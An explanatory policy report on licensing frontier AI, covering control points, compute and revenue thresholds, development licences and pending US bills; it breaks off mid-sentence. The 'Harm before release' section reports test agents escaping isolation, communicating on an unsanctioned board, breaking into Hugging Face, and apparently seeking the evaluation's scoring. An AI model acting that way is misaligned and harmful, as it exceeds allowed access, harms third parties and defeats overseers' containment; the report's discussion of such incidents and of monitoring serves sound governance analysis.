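# Licensing and Access Controls for Powerful AI: Rules on Training, Release and Users

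## Where the law can intervene in the life of an AI system

Licensing and access controls are legal rules on who may build a powerful AI system, offer it to others or use it. Most of them target frontier models, which are general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Governments consider such rules because a model that writes software or explains a medical result might also help someone attack a computer network or design a biological weapon, and because developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

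A rule can apply at several points, called control points, between the purchase of chips and the public's use of the finished model. The choice of control point matters because a ban that a government could enforce in a single data centre may be impossible to enforce a month later, once thousands of people have a copy of the model.

### From chips to a user's account

A company building a new frontier model needs a computing cluster, typically thousands of specialised AI chips, which it either buys or rents from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Hardware on this scale is hard to hide, and cloud providers have records of their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI systems in use, cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require cloud companies to check the identity of customers doing advanced AI development, much as banks check theirs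 under money-laundering law. A regulator could then forbid providers to rent clusters to unlicensed customers, or order them to cut off such customers. Data are harder to trace, and the law regulates their use mostly through documentation requirements. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and a copyright policy, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

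Training starts from random numbers, which the developer adjusts by running huge amounts of data through the cluster. The adjusted numbers become the model's weights. Outsiders see little more than a busy data centre, so a regulator learns of the run only if the developer or the cloud provider reports it. The state could forbid the run, or allow it on conditions such as secure premises and a prior risk assessment. It could also still undo nearly everything, because one company holds the weights and can delete them, unless someone has stolen a copy. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a competing country stealing a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone has released it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish while training is still under way.

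Companies often use a model internally well before the public hears of it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, show how much this version can differ from the one released. Companies often use "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code, change it and launch further training runs. Internal use also lacks the scrutiny that customers, journalists and rivals give a public release. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. The rules that cover internal use of AI are loose. The California and New York laws apply to it but do not define "extensively", the word that triggers coverage. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no means of enforcement against a system that never left the company. A regulator with access could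 order the company to switch the system off, but could not undo what the system had already contributed to the company's code or to the design of the next model.

Testing goes on throughout and intensifies before release. At this stage a regulator can learn most about the model itself, by reading the developer's results or by examining the model directly, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does under agreements with five developers. The regulator could forbid the release or attach conditions, and a refusal would take nothing away from the public, who do not have the model yet. But tests can miss abilities, because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than any tester can try. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that users kept finding new abilities in models already on the market, sometimes just by asking a model to reason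 step by step.

The developer then decides how to release the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider can log requests, patch the model or withdraw it, so a regulator can order any of these steps. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. An order to the developer does not affect those copies. Weights can also leak from a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The next month a Stanford team used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The team took its model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. *Beyond Training* concludes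 that a regime working only through the big cloud companies leaves open-weight models ungoverned.

The last point at which the law can intervene is when a person uses the system through an account. The provider can ask who that person is, monitor the conversation and close the account. The state mostly acts through the provider. It could require the provider to turn away certain people or to check users' identity and purpose before giving them access. A provider can reopen a closed account in minutes but cannot recall a dangerous answer. A user's intention is hard for anyone to determine. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is harmless in a company's internal communications but harmful when a propagandist uses it, though the model does the same thing in both cases.

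The law intervenes mostly in the later stages of this sequence, after the important choices have been made. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts 33 governance provisions by stage. All 22 that apply to the later stages require someone to produce evidence. Of the 11 that apply to the earlier stages, ten aim to shape design decisions but have no enforcement behind them. The EU's AI Act also concentrates its enforcement on the later stages, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover. By then, any corrupted training data has already affected the weights. The exact count depends on how one sorts the provisions, but Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion by reading the statutes individually.

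### What each legal instrument lets the state do

A government can use several instruments at any of these control points. The table runs from the least state power to the most.

| Instrument | What it asks of the developer | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pay for harm that it causes | Nothing before the harm; afterwards, courts can award damages |
| Reporting duty | Tell the government about specified facts or incidents by a deadline | Learn what is going on, and punish silence |
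| Registration | File details of itself, a model or a training run, without waiting for permission | Know who is active, and punish unregistered activity |
| Approval | Submit a particular product and wait for a decision | Refuse the product, or clear it on conditions |
| Licence | Get permission for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits, and keep to its terms | Refuse, set conditions, inspect and revoke |

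*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes registration from licensing by the burden on the applicant and the aim of the regulator. Registration is close to a formality and lets the government monitor an activity. Licensing usually requires officials to review and deliberate before the activity begins. For example, an American who agrees to act for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department within ten days. A vaccine maker must submit its studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for a review, which sometimes includes a factory inspection.

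Approval and licensing overlap. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation, modelled on the rules for aviation, medicines and nuclear power, as a licensing and certification framework that clears a product for development, production and marketing. In practice, an approval concerns one product, such as a finished model, whereas a licence can cover an activity or a whole company. The holder can lose a licence for bad conduct even if each product is sound.

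A rule's legal name is a poor guide to how restrictive it is. Guha and colleagues note that American pesticide "registration" works as a licence because it includes a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval. A disclosure duty can likewise cost so much that it works as a ban on smaller firms. Regulators can also fail to use the powers they have. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55 per cent of the sample had broken federal reporting rules. Officials avoided imposing the penalties, which could run to thousands of dollars a day.

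Liability appeals to people who distrust any requirement for prior permission, because it lets developers proceed but makes them bear the risk. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, relied partly on liability. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue for breaches. Smith reports that people often support licences because liability applies only after harm has occurred. That may be good enough for a small accident, but not for a disaster that causes more damage than the company's assets could cover.

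### Licensing development or licensing deployment

The idea of requiring permission before an AI system is released goes back at least to 2017, when a law review article by Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", an agency that could review algorithms before their deployment, as Guha and colleagues recount. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, considered the idea for frontier models. They saw three problems that ordinary software does not pose to the same degree: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model; and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. They doubted that penalties after the event would be enough, so they considered licensing, with separate licences for developing a model and for deploying it widely.

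The deployment licence was the more familiar idea. As with medicines, a company would build its product and then show that it met safety standards before selling it. The paper gave several reasons to doubt that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and try them out on paid testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on sale because the developer wants to use them to make other things, such as intellectual property, and distribute those instead. Overseeing development would also show the regulator what models were coming.

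A development licence has to rest on different evidence, because before a training run there is no model to test and the regulator can judge only the developer and its premises. The paper suggests conditions of this kind: security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* goes further, proposing that developers make the safety case for release before development begins. Such a case would consist largely of forecasts, which seems at odds with the finding that capabilities arrive unexpectedly.

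Requiring permission at the research stage is less common, but it has precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they can fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Smith later extended the scheme to cover hardware. Under that version, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in an approved centre and would have to apply again before offering the model to customers.

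The 2023 paper was more hesitant about licensing than its reputation suggests. It held that only the highest-risk activities would warrant licensing, that licensing the systems of that year might burden developers more than the danger justified, and that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, slow safety research and entrench the largest companies. Its concern about internal use has since gained more force than its other reasons for looking at development. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI generated roughly 90 per cent of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's as setting a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A rule that applies only from release would not cover these internal uses.

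### Four tests for comparing the rules

Controls on a data centre differ greatly from those on a teenager's chatbot account, but the same four tests apply to both: how many parties must comply, whether anyone can detect a breach, whether the state can reverse a mistake, and what lawful users lose.

Rules on frontier developers cover far fewer parties than rules on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, estimated that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier. More than a billion people use AI. A government could station an inspector in each of ten companies but could not supervise a billion people this way, so it would depend on providers to carry out a rule about users. Even if the providers' checks misjudged only one person in a hundred, they would misjudge ten million people in a billion. Rules on open weights fall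 in between. Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and worried that even a small share of these could overwhelm a registry.

Ten companies are easy to find, but a forbidden experiment inside one of them may leave no outward sign. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have let officials demand code and weights, but Kwon and Casper observe that the officials would already have to know which company to ask. An unapproved public release, by contrast, is visible outside the company.

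A regulator that wrongly blocks a hosted model can reverse the decision a month later, with the loss of a month's use. If it wrongly permits one, it can order the provider to withdraw it, but it cannot undo any harm done in the meantime. A wrong decision to permit open weights is close to permanent. This is the best argument for treating hosted and open-weight releases differently, and it holds even for someone who thinks any given model poses little danger.

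Anderljung and colleagues concede that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Restrictions on open weights affect academics who study large models and businesses that want them cheaply, while identity checks burden everyone with an account. Refusing to allow a training run also deprives lawful users of whatever the model would have offered, but because they never learn what that was, the loss is easy to overlook.

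### From 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing system, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed an independent body to run one. President Biden's executive order that October went only as far as reporting requirements. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", though California and New York still enacted lighter transparency laws before the end of the year. CSIS dates the shift back toward controls to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. A June executive order set up a voluntary review. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that by the end of that month OpenAI, under government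 pressure, had agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models at first only to recipients the government had vetted. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a bill pending in Congress that would require approval before release, and Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) describes another that would require a permit to work on advanced AI at all.

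## Deciding which systems are covered

The bills now before Congress would require permission only for the most powerful AI systems, so each bill needs a test to separate those systems from the many thousands of others. Legislators and researchers have suggested four main kinds of test, based on the computation used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured capability, and how far it is from the best model of the day.

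Fewer of the four criteria can be used before a model is trained. A developer applying for a development licence can state how much computation it plans to use and what it earned last year, but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. An official deciding on a release can examine the finished model and use any of the four.

California's 2025 transparency law, S.B. 53, requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the legislature's criteria for them. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will apply to them. The determination should be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to verify it. S.B. 53 uses computation and revenue, which meet these criteria much better than capability does.

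| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, with access to the cluster's records | A given capability needs less compute each year |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Says little about the model |
| Spending on training | Roughly, from the budget | Yes, with access to the accounts | A given capability costs less each year |
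| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Results vary with how the tester runs the test |
| Distance from the best model | Only if the regulator publishes the current line | Only with data on rival models | Yesterday's dangerous models drop out |

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No known model had reached the higher threshold at the time. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the first model in Epoch AI's database to do so was xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, on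 20 January 2025.

The order's compute threshold stayed in use after the order ended. S.B. 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and several other US texts use the same figure. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the provider may argue otherwise.

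For a language model, a standard approximation needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. In the forward pass, the model processes the token, using each parameter in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, adding four more operations.

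Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these, the estimate uses the active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing any one token. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This model's training compute is well above the EU threshold and about a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data when it plans the run, so it knows in advance which laws will apply. An inspector who doubts those figures can use the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to make a separate estimate of the compute.

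### What the estimate leaves out

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Developers have since begun to rely more on other methods.

One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to good answers. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o further training of this kind and letting it reason for longer before answering. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for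 pretraining, and the article estimates that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

Lawmakers can deal with part of this by also counting the computation used in later stages of training. S.B. 53 already includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. But a sum gives every operation equal weight, so in the o1 example the step that accounted for most of the difference would add less than 10 per cent to the count.

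Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to handle because regulators typically count only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need only 3 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. DistilBERT was a small model with modest abilities, and the ratio may not hold for today's systems. Still, developers can end up below a threshold this way without trying to evade the law. Companies generally like small models because they are cheaper and faster to run, and Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

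Developers also use existing models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but the 2023 order did not. Neither covers reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Some gains also come after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to tools, which uses no additional training compute.

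Another gap arises when one company modifies another's model. Under S.B. 53, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. A start-up that downloads a powerful open-weight model and retrains it with less computing than that falls outside the definition. This exempts thousands of harmless businesses, but also anyone who retrains the model this way to remove its safeguards.

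### How a fixed line ages

Even a perfect count of operations would go out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, far below the American threshold, and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, below the European one.

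In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for models going back to the first Claude in 2023. At almost the same time, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far less, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and not only to more compute, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

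McCandlish clarified that the low figures include training after pretraining, so uncounted reinforcement learning does not explain them, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under S.B. 53, though its smaller models would be exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model. The disclosure is consistent with the estimate by Ho and colleagues but does not confirm it, since Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models and no figure for any one of them.

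Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, as IT之家 reported. It had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported S.B. 53. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But with efficiency rising sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. A threshold of 10^25 in December 2026 would therefore cover about the same level of capability as 10^26 did when California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025.

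McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving a serious incident outside the rules. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under S.B. 53. The official may not have meant the compute threshold, though. S.B. 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and the attack may not have met that definition, whatever the size of the models involved.

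### When too many models qualify

Efficiency gains let some capable models stay under a threshold, but growing budgets push more and more models over it, and lowering the threshold adds to that number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI projected a month later that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

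These forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80 models. It also counted a model and its later variants as one, so a law that treats each variant as a separate product would cover more. But both forecasts relied on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such estimates have been too high for at least one leading company, so the true number of models above 10^26 may be lower than either forecast.

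A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that applies to every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. Developers could not calculate the threshold themselves, because companies keep their training compute secret from competitors, but the regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish the threshold.

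A moving threshold releases older models from the rules as the frontier advances. If the largest run to date used 10^27 operations, the rule would cover runs above 10^26. Once someone completed a run of 10^28, it would cover only runs above 10^27, and a developer could build a new copy of last year's most dangerous model without falling under it.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on which danger the government is worried about. If it fears abilities that nobody has seen before, it should watch the most advanced models and raise the threshold as they advance. If it fears a known ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, a model with that ability remains just as dangerous after better models come out. The threshold then has to fall as the ability takes less compute to produce, and the number of covered models will grow. No single threshold can serve both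 purposes, and much of the disagreement over the right number comes from people who have different purposes in mind.

### Measuring capability directly

Regulators can cover models based on what they can do instead of how many operations were used to train them. This is feasible for release approval, and it accounts for everything that an operation count misses, including distillation and clever training methods. But it is difficult to get a test result that a court could rely on.

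An AI system's measured capability depends on how it is tested. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Testers normally cap how much computation an agent may use. When the institute raised the caps, the agents solved harder tasks, and the most advanced systems appeared to be improving at a different rate. A legal threshold based on test scores would thus have to specify the computation cap and the tools as well as the questions. Otherwise a developer could keep a model below the threshold by testing it with little computation. Even a generous cap would quickly become outdated if users could soon afford more computation.

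According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months, because those models all score close to the maximum. Their combined scale avoids this problem, and a regulator could use something like it to measure how far a model is from the best one without relying on compute. But the scale measures general ability, and a model with a middling overall score could still be very good at attacking computer networks. A law about cyberattacks would need to test for that skill.

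A more basic problem is that someone must test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it. If all models had to be tested, every hobbyist who releases one on Hugging Face would need to have it evaluated, even if the rule turned out not to apply.

Pretraining loss is a measure that falls between compute and capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the leading laboratories agree on a common limit for this loss and hold to it until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. A developer can read the loss during training, which makes it more useful for a development licence than an exam at the end. A licence could, for instance, require the developer to stop at an agreed value. Comparing companies would require a shared set of test text that none of them had trained on, and the loss of the raw model does not reflect what reinforcement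 learning or tools add later.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue tests exist mainly to spare small companies. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to S.B. 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. The increase did not reflect any change in how dangerous the models were. The final law imposes its full duties on developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Those that meet only the compute threshold must publish a more basic transparency report.

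A revenue threshold identifies reasonably well which companies can afford to write a long safety plan, but it is a poor guide to which might cause a disaster. A new company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and its security may be worse than that of a firm with a large compliance department. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid the test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

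A spending test would cover a rich start-up. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it, has no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that a single model cost at least $5 million. Spending thresholds, like compute thresholds, become outdated. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that better algorithms and hardware would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a capability that initially costs $100 million would cost about $25 million after one year and $100,000 after five.

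### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a modest case for counting operations. They treat compute as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and argue that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The article by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers criticises the practice but reaches a similar view, because a developer allocates most of the compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it means the same thing at every company. No alternative offers all three advantages to an official deciding on a development licence.

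The argument is weaker than it was in 2024. It assumes that the most capable models will also be among the largest, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that some frontier models were smaller than outsiders believed. On LessWrong, backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov was less alarmed, and guessed that even with the newest methods, a model on the level of Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations. That guess rests on estimates of Anthropic's unpublished figures, but if it is right, a threshold of 10^25 operations would still work as a filter for the strongest systems, though perhaps not for long.

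A crude filter is acceptable if it places little burden on the models it wrongly selects. Registering a harmless model takes a company an afternoon, so a registration rule can start at 10^25 operations or lower. Waiting for a licence can delay a company by months, and a legislature would want better evidence than an operation count before imposing that delay. For a release, the evidence can come from tests of the finished model, but for a training run it would have to come from the developer's previous model and from measurements during the run.

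Some duties need no size threshold. McCandlish argues that rules should also be based on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, which depends on how a company uses its models. California is moving in this direction. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, along with a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

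Any numerical threshold that stays in the law will need regular revision. California's technology department must send the legislature its first recommendations on the S.B. 53 definitions by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, but it can only recommend changes. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a threshold that was right at one annual review will be six times too high by the next, and 36 times too high a year later if the legislature has not acted.

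## Licensing the training of a model

Under a development licence, a company needs permission before it starts a training run that would cross the legal threshold. No American law requires this today, so the details come from proposals, some only a page or two long.

### From application to revocation

Because there is no model to test yet, the application has to describe the size of the planned run, where the cluster is and who will have access to it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything), proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that applicants also submit a plan for managing the risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous.

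The most useful part of such a plan is the list of results that would make the developer stop. Companies have already made such promises voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems outgrow their safeguards. A company can rewrite its own promise when a competitor gets ahead, but if the promise were a licence condition, the company would need the regulator's consent to change it.

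For security conditions, Smith suggests secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access the model, programmes to catch disloyal insiders, and hardware-based protection for the weights. Security is the firmest part of a development licence because an inspector can check all of these measures before the training run begins, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Smith also proposes that testers examine the model at regular intervals during training. They could do this because developers save copies of the weights as they go. But a copy from the middle of pretraining has not yet had the reinforcement learning that may account for much of the finished model's ability, so a reassuring result at that point is weak evidence about the finished model. A sensible schedule would include a test after each stage of training and delay the next stage until the results are in.

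The regulator also has to know that the run in progress is the one it approved. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, with its owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data involved. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify that companies were slowing down their research, but a licensing authority could use the same logs to check whether a run had exceeded its permitted size.

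If the licence ended with the training run, the company could use the model internally however it liked. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a light form of control over this period. The bill, proposed by a Democrat and a Republican, would monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own. ControlAI would go much further and forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, that would stop work at Anthropic, where AI was already writing about 90 per cent of the code. One compromise would be to let a model write code but require separate permission before it launches training experiments by itself. Even this rule would be hard to enforce, because the same agent often does both in an afternoon.

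A permit for a single training run expires when the run ends, but a company-wide licence needs a renewal date. If one licence covers everything a company does, a regulator will hesitate to revoke it, because that would cut off every hospital and business that depends on the company's older models. Smith describes the option of separate licences for training and deployment, which would let the regulator stop the next model and leave existing services running. Smith also mentions a lighter design, in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy a model but can be refused one if it trained the model unsafely. Developers would not have to wait for permission to train, but the regulator would step in too late to prevent a theft of the model.

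### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI divides the permission differently, between the people who train models, the people who own the computers and the people who build products.

A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations. Cloud providers and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 operations per second, and they must track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence and must declare the application's purpose and the sector where people will use it.

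The compute licence would cover far more facilities than could train a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed, so the threshold equals about 100 chips. A cluster of that size would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it harder for a developer to combine several small clusters unnoticed, but it would also require paperwork from many universities and ordinary companies.

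The application licence covers even more people, because thousands of small firms build products on a few large models. ControlAI therefore proposes automatic approval for any application that closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant new abilities. For most applicants, the licence would amount to registration. ControlAI includes it because a company might otherwise develop a general-purpose model, get approval for one narrow use, and avoid the rules that apply in other sectors.

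ControlAI would ban some systems regardless of size: superintelligence, AI that develops other AI, systems that break out of their environment, and systems whose developer has no safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. A board of experts could order a shutdown. A version of the proposal for governments in general, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would let the regulator withdraw licences, delete the offending systems and pursue developers under criminal law.

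These rules need more careful drafting. The American version forbids development "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the opposite of what ControlAI means.

### Harm before release

The main argument for controlling training is that a model can do damage before anyone applies to release it, if it is stolen, escapes from a test environment or is used internally. Until 2026, proponents of this argument relied largely on forecasts.

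In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the outside world. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The office, which was promoting a bill, quoted some of the most alarming messages, including "We should obey collective". In METR's less dramatic account, the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

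A rule that began at release would not have applied to the test. A development licence could have required someone outside the project to try to get out of the test environment before the agents went in, and limited the first trial to a dozen agents. It could also have required automatic monitoring of traffic between agents, with a stop if any appeared where there should have been none. Monitoring might have made the most difference, because a duty to report incidents within a day or two is of little use if the company needs two weeks to notice one.

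A written safety plan alone would probably have achieved nothing, because OpenAI believed its agents were isolated and would have written that in the plan. A licensing authority would also have to order tests of this kind to find out whether a model is good at hacking, and each test risks another accident. The licence would therefore need rules for the tests as well as for the model.

The incident is a stronger argument for controlling internal use than for controlling training. Strict rules on testing might have prevented the break-in without stopping OpenAI from training anything. Theft is the stronger reason to intervene before a run, because the weights become worth stealing during training and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If a regulator first inspects the building after the run, the weights may already have been stolen.

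### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval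 before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins adds that they would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their data centres and digital systems.

In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins also reports proposed ten-year bans on working in the industry.

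Published accounts of the bill differ on points that would matter a great deal to a developer:

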